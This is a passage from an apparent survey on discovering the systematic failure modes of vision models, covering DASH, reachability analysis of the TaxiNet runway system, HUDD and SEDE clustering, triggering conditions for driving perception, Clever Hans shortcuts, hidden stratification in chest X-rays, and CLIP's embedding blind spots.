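A prompt template is also a list of factors, and PromptAttack could not add to it, just as the scenario searches could not add an umbrella. Among its 18,720 kinds of minivan picture, a bicycle rack would appear only if the generator happened to draw one. Many driving generators have a similar limit. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes some that create scenes for a risk level or city that the user specifies.

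Listing the conditions to test still has an advantage over an open search, which can easily miss a condition that engineers already know they should test. When Metzen and colleagues prompted only for an image of a car, at least one of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type made up less than 0.01% of the results. Every combination made up more than 0.5% when they named each one in the prompt.

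People can also extend a list as they learn from the results. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that ResNet-18 did worse on a mug when its inside was visible. They suspected that the model relied on seeing coffee, so they added a control that filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. From only 20.7% of viewpoints, the model's prediction stayed the same for every mixture. This took one researcher less than a day, but it still required a person to suspect that coffee mattered.

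Some searches vary inputs in ways that nobody has to put into words. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to handle it. The search varies only shape.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, offer the best reply to the objection that a generator can only search a list. They looked for images in which vision-language models report an object that is absent. For each of 380 objects, a language model writes 50 starting prompts. An image generator converts each prompt into numbers that guide the drawing, and the method adjusts those numbers to minimize

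−log p − log(1 − d),

where p is the probability that the tested model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and d is a separate detector's confidence that the object is there. Suppose the object is a leopard. An image without one might have p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, for a total of about 0.16. If the generator simply drew a leopard, with p = 0.99 and d = 0.95, the total would be about 3. The search therefore favours images that fool the model without showing a leopard. The adjusted numbers need not correspond to any phrase, so the search can move away from its starting prompts.

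The method then uses the generated image only to retrieve similar real images from ReLAION-5B, a later version of LAION-5B. It keeps those that fool the tested model and contain no leopard according to the detector, then retrieves more like them. A flaw in the generated image therefore can't produce a false finding by itself, though an error by the detector can.

For PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, this search found 3,895 clusters of misleading images, compared with 1,892 when the researchers retrieved images using only the written prompts. One cluster consisted of pictures of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. Few engineers would have thought to test beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that PaliGemma may make this mistake because some beads have a leopard pattern, although the beads in the cluster did not.

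The clusters contain only images that caused the model to make errors, so they don't show how often it fails on beads in general. The researchers also chose in advance to look for objects that the model wrongly reports, and supplied the list of objects. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a method that also varies the questions, by training one model to generate questions that another answers incorrectly. The method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that none of the alternatives had tested.

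## Linking perception errors to unsafe behaviour of vehicles and robots

Most of the searches so far judge a model on one input at a time. But a vehicle or robot acts on the model's output, and its movement changes what the camera sees next. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) points out that, for a fast drone, the same wrong prediction is much more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway. A small error that persists can also carry the machine further off course than a large error in a single image.

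### Large harmless errors and small dangerous ones

Their main test case was TaxiNet, a research system that steers a light aircraft along a runway. A neural network looks at each image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, in metres, and its heading relative to the centreline, θ, in degrees. A controller then sets the turn rate

u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂),

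where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and leaves the runway when it is 10 m from the centreline. Treat the expression in brackets as an angle in degrees and u as radians per second, so that an angle of 6° turns the aircraft at about 6° per second.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead when the network misjudges its position by 8 m in a single image. The controller turns the aircraft at about 6° per second, but at 33 images per second the error lasts only 0.03 seconds, so the heading changes by about 0.2°. If the later estimates are correct, the aircraft stays within about 3 cm of the centreline.

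If every estimate places the aircraft 3 m too far to the left, the controller steers right until the estimated distance from the centreline is zero. The aircraft then settles 3 m to the right of the centreline but stays on the runway.

Finally, suppose glare hides the centreline and the network keeps estimating that the aircraft is 1 m to the left, wherever it is. The controller turns right until the two terms cancel, at a heading of 0.74/0.44, or about 1.7°. The aircraft then drifts sideways at 5 × sin 1.7°, or about 0.15 m/s, and leaves the runway after about 70 seconds. The error starts at 1 m and grows because the estimate stays fixed as the aircraft moves. An engineer who tested the network on images taken near the centreline would have ranked the harmless 8 m error as much worse.

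### Finding the states that lead to failure

Chakraborty and Bansal search for starting states from which the system will fail, rather than for images with large errors. The aircraft's state consists of its position across and along the runway and its heading. These three numbers are much easier to search than all possible images.

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the edge of the runway, counted as negative when the aircraft is off the runway. For TaxiNet, l(x) = 10 − |p|. The value V(x) is the smallest l the aircraft reaches on a run from x. If it gets as close as 3 m to the edge and then recovers, V is 3. If it ends up 1 m off the runway, V is −1. The states with V at or below zero make up the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states that lead to failure within a given time.

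The method has four steps:

1. Lay a grid over the states. For TaxiNet, the researchers used 101 values for each of the three numbers, or about 1.03 million states.
2. Render the camera image at every state in a flight simulator, and record the turn rate that the network and controller produce.
3. Work backwards in time to find V. In small steps, V(x, t) is the smaller of l(x) and V(x′, t + Δt), where x′ is the state that follows x. A state 0.5 m inside the edge is unsafe if the controller's turn takes the aircraft from there to a state with a value of −0.2.
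4. Collect the images from the unsafe states and look for what they have in common.

The procedure saves time by reusing results. It needs only one image per state, whereas a simulated run needs a new image at every moment. It took about 6.5 hours in total. The researchers estimated that simulating a run from every state, at six seconds of computing per run, would have taken about 68 days.

Some starting states are unsafe even with perfect vision, because the aircraft is too close to the edge to turn in time. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore repeated the calculation with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The states that were unsafe only with the network's estimates were unsafe because of its errors.

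### The runway marking

The unsafe set was unusually large for aircraft starting 110 m along the runway, to the right of the centreline. Images from a simulated run starting in one of these states showed that the network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the controller steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway.

The aircraft stayed on the runway when the marking was covered with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was hard to see. In a further test, the error in the estimated position grew as the marking alone was gradually brightened in the night image. Together, these tests are good evidence that the marking caused the failure.

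Although darkness helped elsewhere, the aircraft failed only at night from some states near the left edge, because the network detected the centreline poorly in the dark. An engineer who compared average accuracy by day and by night could easily have missed both failures.

Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to produce one runway-marking failure. At six seconds per run, that is only about 15 minutes, so simpler methods could also have produced it. But a random search would have produced it among other failures, and someone would have had to recognize it as distinct. A bulge in the map of unsafe states at one stretch of runway drew attention to it. The marking was part of the simulated scenery, not a variable in the search, and a person found it by looking at the images.

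The same researchers also studied a wheeled robot that navigates offices by camera. It collided with table corners and chair legs, and tried to pass through gaps that were too narrow. It also drove into one wall. When the researchers changed that wall's colour to match another wall, the network chose a path along the floor instead. The state now had five numbers and the grid had about 24 million points, so the calculation took 6.5 days. Adding a sixth number with 21 values would make the grid 21 times larger, so the method is impractical for machines with many moving parts.

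### Image-level error compared with system failure

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network trained to approximate V. They included three times of day and two cloud conditions, and analysed five runways. The calculation for one runway took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid.

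They also tested whether image-level error predicts danger. They marked a state as a failure if the vision network's error there exceeded a threshold, then compared these labels with the unsafe set. The two disagreed, because the aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway from some states with large errors and left it from some states with small errors. Changing the threshold did not fix the disagreement.

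Disagreement between models was no better at identifying unsafe states. The researchers trained five versions of the vision network and treated a large spread in their estimates as a warning. In some unsafe states all five gave similar wrong estimates, and in some safe states their estimates differed widely.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used the unsafe set to label 240,000 images and trained a classifier to recognize images that precede a failure. They set its threshold so that it should flag 99.5% of such images, but this guarantee holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. On evening images, which the classifier had not seen in training, it flagged an average of 99.2% of those that precede a failure and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. On one new runway, its accuracy was only about 71% because it raised many false alarms. It also missed failures caused by yellow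 lines, which none of the training runways had.

When the classifier flagged an image, a fallback controller slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s. This cut the unsafe share of states by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. Part of that reduction may be due to the length of the analysis. The original analysis covered 10 seconds, but at 25 images per second the fallback needs 20 seconds to stop the aircraft. If the researchers used the same 10 seconds here, an aircraft still moving slowly toward the edge when the 10 seconds ended would count as safe.

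Retraining the vision network on images from the unsafe states shrank the unsafe set by 20%. On another runway, the retrained network did worse than the original from some states, and some runs failed where a second runway merged from the side. Repairs to a closed-loop system can therefore remove some failures and introduce others, as they do in image classification.

All these results depend on the simulator, which must reproduce both the camera images and the aircraft's motion. The Gemini Robotics team's tests of its two-armed robot depend on generated video in the same way. Those tests cover one starting scene at a time and don't map all the unsafe states.

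### From failing images to rules about a scene

Engineers often have no closed-loop simulator, only a set of real images on which a network failed. Safety standards still require them to identify the conditions behind the failures. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) developed HUDD, a method for identifying these conditions. They worked with IEE, a supplier of car sensors whose networks estimate where a driver is looking and whether the driver is drowsy.

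HUDD groups failing images by which parts of the network contributed most to the wrong output. It passes the output's score back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has a score of 0.6 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. The scores for a whole layer form a heatmap.

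The method then measures the distance between each pair of heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer that gives the tightest groups. The inner layers are useful because they tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background. A related method, SAFE, clusters features extracted from the images, so it does not need heatmaps.

An engineer looks at a few images from each HUDD group and tries to identify the cause of the errors. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains that the engineer then judges how likely the situation is, how much harm it could do and what to do about it. *HUDD* (2022), which presents the software, gives adding a camera at a different angle as an example of a remedy other than more training.

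Grouping can reveal a danger that average accuracy hides. One simulator of eye images draws the head's angle evenly from 160° to 220°, so few images show the head turned fully to one side, where one eye is barely visible. A network could fail on most of these images and still have high average accuracy.

For retraining, HUDD selects new images whose heatmaps lie close to the failure groups, and people label only those. In tests on six networks, this raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Engineers still have to work out which failures are dangerous, because HUDD starts from errors on single images and does not model what the car does next.

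### SEDE's rules

An engineer may notice that all the faces in a group point left but miss that the light also comes from a certain angle. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with SEDE, which expresses each HUDD group as a rule about simulator settings. For example, a rule might be that the network fails when the head turns by more than 60° and the light comes from above 45°.

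For each group, SEDE searches for simulator settings that produce varied images with heatmaps like those of the real failures. It then looks for similar images on which the network fails and, for each of these, a close neighbour on which the network succeeds. Comparing the two sets helps to separate the cause of the failures from accidental similarities. If the failing and successful images all show blue eyes, eye colour is probably irrelevant. A standard rule-learning algorithm finds the settings that separate the two sets. SEDE also adds the range of any setting that the failures share, because a condition can matter even when some successful images meet it.

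The researchers tested SEDE on a network that locates facial landmarks and two that classify head pose. HUDD had divided the networks' failures into 31 groups, and SEDE produced rules for 26 of them. To check the rules, they generated 500 new images for each. For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower on these images than on random simulated images. By the p-values they report, 21 of these differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 26 tests. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 87.0% on random images.

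These checks used simulated images. The retraining experiment is a better test of whether the rules apply to real faces, because it measured accuracy on real photographs. The table gives the original accuracy and the change after retraining, in percentage points.

| Network | Original accuracy | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | −2.7 | −0.1 | +6.1 |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | −7.3 | −5.9 | +4.5 |
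| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.0% | +4.5 | +9.6 | +18.7 |

HUDD's result in this comparison was much worse than its best earlier one. It had to select from randomly generated simulator images, few of which may have shown the dangerous conditions.

SEDE's gains may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers measured them on the same real test images they had used to find the failure groups. They also retrained each network three times and kept the version that did best on those images. For head pose, all of these images showed one person, so the gain may partly reflect that person's face.

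A SEDE rule can include only factors that the simulator can vary. For one group, the search found no settings that made the network fail, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. For four other groups, the search found no images that resembled the real failures. All four involved the simpler simulator, which has 13 settings instead of 23, and the researchers attribute the problem to its limited controls.

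Such a blank result is useful because it suggests the cause lies outside the simulator's list. A misleading rule would be worse. For example, if drivers with large earrings were usually photographed with their heads turned, SEDE might find failures at the same head angle and return a rule that mentions only the angle. The engineer should compare each rule with the real images in its group before acting on it.

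The search is also slow. It took about 80 hours per group with the simpler simulator and 400 with the detailed one.

### Triggering conditions from a list

In driving safety, the conditions that SEDE describes are called triggering conditions if they contribute to hazardous behaviour. Engineers can also start from a list of conditions and work out how each would affect the vehicle. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) does this for a robot vehicle that brakes when its lidar, a laser distance sensor, detects an obstacle. Its conditions come from ISO 21448 and a British standard.

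The robot needs a minimum distance to stop before a stationary object:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)² / 2b,

where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s², d is about 40 m. Snow that cuts the lidar's range to 45 m degrades perception but leaves the robot able to stop. Snow that cuts it to 35 m can cause a collision.

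Safety depends on the road as well as the sensor. If rain reduced the robot's deceleration to 3 m/s², it would need about 57 m to stop, and a range of 45 m would no longer be enough. The lidar data could be the same with or without the rain. Heavy fog could instead make the robot brake unnecessarily, because the lidar may detect the fog itself as an obstacle.

This analysis connects each perception problem to a hazard, but it can assess only conditions that are already on the list.

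### Triggering conditions from surprising scenes

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extend the list using recorded data. The method starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with a probability for each combination. Experts proposed that a lidar system misses objects because of occlusion, reflection or truncation (part of the object is out of view). Weather affects reflection by changing the road surface and the light.

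The model's probabilities come from counts in the training data. If the system missed 20 of 1,000 training objects that were fully visible and without reflection, the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a miss under these conditions. The method then looks for test scenes that the model explains poorly.

Suppose a test scene contains 20 such vehicles and the system misses three. The method computes the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable as these misses. If the share is 3%, each miss has a p-value of 0.03 and counts as surprising at the 5% level. A scene is suspicious if more than 5% of its objects are surprising. The three misses alone make up 15%, so the method flags the scene for the experts.

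The experts notice that the scene shows dense traffic and add traffic density to the model. After they recount, the model might give a visible vehicle in dense traffic a 15% chance of being missed. If more than 5% of training outcomes are at least that improbable, the three misses are no longer surprising. The researchers accept or reject a proposed condition based partly on whether the number of flagged scenes falls.

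They tried this on lidar recordings, mostly from European highways. On average, the method flagged 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. In the run they examined for missed objects, the experts saw no new condition in 29 flagged scenes and at least one in 33. They tested three of the proposed conditions:

| Proposed condition | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
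|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Highway or urban road | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for urban roads was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from them. Traffic density also explained many surprising cases of occlusion, where the number of flagged scenes fell by 49.5%.

A fall in flagged scenes does not prove that a condition causes misses. Adee and colleagues note that a third factor could influence both traffic density and the misses. Their method also assumes that rare scenes appear in the test data but not in the training data, yet they split the data at random. A rare condition that appears in both sets may already have shaped the model's probabilities, so it may no longer stand out.

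The experts were free to name conditions that nobody had labelled, and in five scenes they named cars loaded on a trailer. This is more specific than traffic density, and an engineer might well not have thought of it. But the researchers could not test it because the recordings had no labels for it. Someone would first have to mark every car on a trailer in the recordings, including those that the lidar system had detected correctly.

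## Whether the methods find factors that nobody had listed

Finding a failure is useful even when its cause was already on an engineer's list. But a test campaign can't vary a factor that nobody has written down, so a method that adds to the list does something that a faster search of the list cannot. Findings fall into four grades, according to what people knew before the search:

- A planted factor is one that researchers used to build a failure into the model themselves.
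- A new combination consists of listed factors whose values nobody had tested together.
- An overlooked factor is one that some experts knew could matter but that was missing from the test list.
- A new factor is one that nobody had suggested could affect such a model.

A new factor can be something ordinary, such as the beads that PaliGemma misidentified as leopards. The top grade is provisional, because finding a single earlier report of a factor would change its grade from new to overlooked.

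Most of the quantitative evidence concerns factors that researchers planted. Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of its tests, and PlaneSpot covered 88% of the blind spots in drawn shapes but 48% of those in photographs. The bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues found the white and brown dogs that they had removed from the training data. These results show whether a method can find a factor known to be present, but they give little evidence about whether it can find factors the researchers never thought of.

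The GESD benchmark also measures how well methods recover a list, because the researchers overwrote every error outside the experts' slices. A language model that received no images scored nearly as high as HiBug2 on this benchmark.

The methods often find new combinations of factors that were already listed. PromptAttack found orange minivans that classifiers took for snowplows, HiBug2 found black bears near man-made objects, and SEDE writes rules over a simulator's settings. Some of these are surprising, but a longer search of the same list would have found them.

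The methods have found fewer factors that nobody had listed. Spotlight returned a group of Spanish reviews from a dataset with no label for language. Experts who inspected flagged lidar scenes identified traffic density and cars on trailers as factors. Researchers used a map of unsafe states to find the runway marking that drew a simulated aircraft off course. In each case, a person identified the factor after the algorithm had narrowed down where to look.

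The best candidates for new factors among these results are PaliGemma's beads and the clock hands behind an ImageNet classifier's errors on vine snakes. Someone writing a test plan probably would not have listed either, but neither experiment compared its findings with a plan written beforehand. Two older cases are better documented, so we can tell who noticed what.

### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

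*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes small patches from across an image. They did about equally well on horses, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

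The researchers then computed heatmaps, which divide a classifier's output among the pixels that contributed to it, much as HUDD's heatmaps do for neurons. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse. The Fisher classifier's heatmap put almost all the weight in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag on close inspection. An average over many horse pictures had the same bright corner. Removing the tag from a picture completely changed the Fisher classifier's heatmap but hardly affected the network's.

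The problem had not shown up in the test score, because the test photographs carried the tags too. The tags helped the classifier answer correctly, so a method that groups errors would have had little evidence of the problem. Psychologists call this kind of success the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) returned to the same classifier with SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps instead of errors. SpRAy links each image's heatmap to similar ones and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps form four nearly separate groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. The position of this gap suggests how many strategies the classifier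 uses, and a person then looks at each group.

SpRAy separated four strategies for classifying horse pictures. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. The researchers confirmed the tag's effect by editing images. Cutting it out of a horse picture weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

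The tag seems to have been a new factor in 2015, since the researchers knew of no earlier report of it. But people found it by looking at heatmaps, without clustering. Four years later, SpRAy found the tag again automatically and sorted the affected images.

SpRAy did reveal one new factor, in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. Large gaps between the eigenvalues for the aeroplane class led them to look more closely at it. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

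This is the best evidence here that clustering can reveal something people miss, because the researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the padding. But the discovery is modest, since the padding came from their own image processing and they could recognize it once they saw the group. An engineer can't tell from one success how many groups a person would have to inspect to find the next.

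### Collapsed lungs without chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied classes that contain unrecognized subgroups. For example, a "lung cancer" label covers both solid and partly solid tumours, and a model may do badly on one kind even when its average performance looks good. They call this hidden stratification and compare three ways of finding it: having an expert list and label the subgroups in advance, having an expert look for patterns in the model's errors, and using an algorithm to cluster the images.

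The CXR14 dataset has 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions, including collapsed lung. It has no label for chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A radiologist identified drains as a factor by reviewing an existing network's errors and noticing that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

A radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. The AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. This difference was not visible in the overall figure of 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains. The patients without drains are the ones who most need a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

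The researchers tried clustering only after this. They ran k-means on the network's features, with two to five clusters, and selected one cluster with many errors and one with few. They did not use the drain labels to choose them. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

An analyst who compared the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains, but one who saw only the high-error cluster would have had to notice that they were missing, which is harder. This is a reason to show people the successes alongside the failures, as LADDER's subtraction does automatically.

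The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. The network's AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and only 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but clustering did not separate the images by either property. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and joint disease in 12% and 8%. Clustering can therefore miss the cause of a large difference in performance.

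Every radiologist knows about chest drains, but the people who built the dataset had not listed them as a factor. A radiologist noticed the problem, and the algorithm's results showed that it could have helped.

Listing subgroups in advance also worked in the same paper. A radiologist labelled subgroups of hip fractures, and the model detected 90.0% of subtle fractures compared with 98.1% of all fractures. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that such a list is limited by its author's understanding, and that a new treatment or disease can make it obsolete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically relevant failures do not always match the records developers have.

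### A failing group without a named cause

A case from 2026 uses the same collection of chest X-rays, but nobody has yet named the factor. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes a search based on each image's mix of spatial frequencies, from low (broad shading) to high (fine detail and noise), rather than on anatomy. The researchers plotted the average strength at each frequency for every image and clustered images whose curves had similar shapes. The scanner, the processing software and the patient could all affect these curves.

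A network trained on X-rays from another hospital to detect fluid around the lungs had an AUROC of 0.835 on the test images. Dividing the images by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray gave groups with AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863. When the images were divided by frequency, the worst group had an AUROC of only 0.645, so none of the recorded properties would have led an engineer to that group.

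However, that score exactly matches the one reported for the outliers, which the researchers pooled from clusters with fewer than ten images. These images may have nothing in common except that they are unusual. The group may also be small. If it had 20 images with fluid and 20 without, the standard error would be about 0.09, and chance could explain much of the gap. Across nine combinations of condition and hospital, scores for the outliers were worse than average in seven and better in two.

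The ordinary clusters provide better evidence. Their AUROC varied more than that of random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much, so frequency content does seem related to the network's performance. An engineer could use it to send unusual X-rays to a radiologist, but would not yet know what to fix.

### Why an embedding may hold more than a list

Nobody has to write down the properties that an embedding represents. CLIP was trained to tell millions of captioned images apart, and this training favored representing anything that people often mention in captions, which covers more properties than any team of engineers could list.

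There is some direct evidence that the methods find factors nobody had listed. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) extracted concepts from several layers of CLIP and found mainly colours and simple patterns in the early layers, objects in the middle ones and whole scenes in the later ones. BiT placed most of the blond men in CelebA in a cluster that contained almost no one else, although it was not trained to recognize them. Similarly, the model that separated Spotlight's Spanish reviews from the others had learned only to rate reviews.

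An embedding can also contain a distinction that a method fails to use. Domino describes its groups by comparing images with phrases. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP fails to distinguish which property belongs to which object when it compares an image with a text, but not when it compares two images or two texts. Domino might therefore form a good group of images showing red cars beside blue buses but describe it poorly.

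Similarly, *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports that most of CLIP's errors on drawn shapes came from a few similar pairs, especially pentagons and hexagons. In the best reported setting, a second matching step raised the share of correct first results from 72.3% to 97.6%. CLIP had evidently encoded the information needed to tell these shapes apart, but a simple comparison of embeddings missed it.

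This is a good reason to look at the images in a group before trusting its description, but it doesn't show that the factor behind a particular failure will be in the embedding.

### What an embedding leaves out

As Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, a search needs features that distinguish the failing inputs from the rest, and an embedding may not contain them.

Suppose that 5% of pedestrians carry umbrellas and that a detector misses all of them, along with 5% of other pedestrians. If the embedding carries no trace of umbrellas, they will be spread evenly through it. The error rate in every region will be about

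0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975,

or 10%. No region stands out, and collecting more images won't change that. A method can still put all the errors in one group by using the labels, but the embedding can't divide that group by cause.

A person looking through the errors would notice the umbrellas much more easily, because about half of the errors (0.05 out of 0.0975) would show one. People look at the image itself, which may be why they noticed the horse tag and the missing drains first. When a clustering method finds nothing, an engineer should still look through a random sample of the errors.

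Sometimes the factor is missing from the images as well. In *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020) imagine health centres that have no CT scanner and record lung cancer patients as having asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on these records cannot learn that there is a third disease, even with better clustering, because the records lack the measurement that distinguishes these patients.

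Their remedy is to obtain new measurements. The procedure sets aside the patients for whom a first model's predictions are uncertain. It then obtains several candidate measurements for a sample of patients, discards the less useful half, and repeats this until one remains. It trains a second model with that measurement and uses that model for the patients it set aside.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, with six sets of measurements and some digits disguised as others. Starting from the weakest set, ordinary training reached 57.5% accuracy, and their procedure reached 87.0% with its largest budget. Starting from the strongest set, the procedure gained nothing (92.5% against 93.4%). In a second experiment, they mislabelled jogging as walking or running and offered data from eight more body sensors. For eight of the nine possible starting sensors, the procedure chose one of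 the two most useful additions.

This procedure can go beyond the existing data, but someone has to supply the candidates, and a health centre that doesn't think of CT scans won't include them. The procedure also assumes that the first model's confident predictions are right, so it cannot find the confident errors that Lakkaraju's team looked for.

### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested what CLIP leaves out by comparing it with DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. The researchers searched two large collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's embedding but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. In one pair, the obvious difference was which way a dog was facing.

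People examined the pairs, named the differences and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs. Human participants answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most vision-language models of the time, many of which used CLIP to process images, answered both questions about a pair correctly less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

GPT-4 then sorted the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and the presence of a small feature. The researchers assembled 15 image pairs for each pattern and tested whether CLIP models could match the images to their captions. The original CLIP matched both images correctly in 19.3% of the pairs, and the best of the larger versions did so in 39.3%. More data and larger networks clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object.

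The researchers selected the pairs for being hard to tell apart, so these percentages don't describe how CLIP does on ordinary images. They still matter for slice discovery, because if a detector fails on vehicles that face left, a method that uses CLIP's embedding may well mix them with vehicles that face right. The tests with drawn shapes support this, since all four methods had trouble with blind spots defined by an object's position.

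The search for pairs can find unlisted factors because it started without a list of patterns and could turn up any difference that DINOv2 represents and CLIP does not. It cannot find a difference that neither network represents. Most of the factors it found were familiar ones, such as counting and orientation, which had at best been overlooked.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that part of the problem is geometric. CLIP gives each image a single vector of length 1 and compares vectors by the angle between them. Their proof starts by showing that, if such a space is to represent simple content well, the vector for a picture of two objects has to point along the sum of the vectors for each object. A sum doesn't record how its parts were paired. If the colours are also added in,

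car + red + bus + blue = car + blue + bus + red,

and the two pictures get the same vector. Kang and colleagues conclude that no space of this kind can represent basic content together with any one of three other things: which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, and negation.

The proof concerns an idealized space, and real embeddings are only approximately sums, so they may retain some of this information. The paper's remedy also keeps CLIP, but compares each part of the image with each word instead of using one vector for the whole image, and it did better on a range of tests. A slice discovery method could similarly cluster parts of images, as some methods for object detection already do.

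*un²CLIP* (2025) and *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) both report that further training raised CLIP's scores on the CLIP-blind pairs. The second paper's method aligns CLIP's embedding with DINOv2's. Scores for single patterns are unreliable, though, because each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.67 points, as *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out. An engineer can also run the same grouping method with two embeddings and inspect the groups that only one of them produces.

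### The argument for a list fixed by safety experts

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) argue instead that slices should follow dimensions that safety experts have fixed in advance as part of the operational design domain. For pedestrians, these include age, clothing colour and degree of occlusion. A developer who learns that a detector misses pedestrians in dark clothing knows what images to collect. Emerging safety standards also call for evidence about stated operating conditions, and a cluster that nobody can describe provides little such evidence.

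Their method tags every image or pedestrian with CLIP and then searches for single attributes and pairs of attributes with high error rates. Because CLIP's tags are often wrong, people check 60 examples of each tag and the method corrects the error rates. Let p be the share of images tagged "hat" that really show a hat, and q the share of the other images that really don't. If the tested model's error rates on the two sets are a and b, the corrected error rate for hats is

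(a·q − b·(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1).

If p is 0.6, q is 0.98, a is 0.33 and b is 0.04, the corrected rate is (0.323 − 0.016) / 0.58, or about 0.53. The uncorrected rate of 0.33 made the problem look much milder because it included wrongly tagged images. The correction assumes that the model does equally badly on hats that CLIP recognizes and hats that it misses. The researchers found that this doesn't always hold, which is expected because a blurred picture can be hard for both networks.

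They first tested whether a large image classifier could recognize a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits from CelebA. It did so in 94.4% of them. The seven worst slices all involved hats, probably because the classifier treated the hat as the main object and answered "artifact". For women in hats, the error rate was 0.38 using CLIP's tags, 0.61 after correction, and 0.69 using the dataset's human labels. The seven slices included the six worst that a search using human labels would return.

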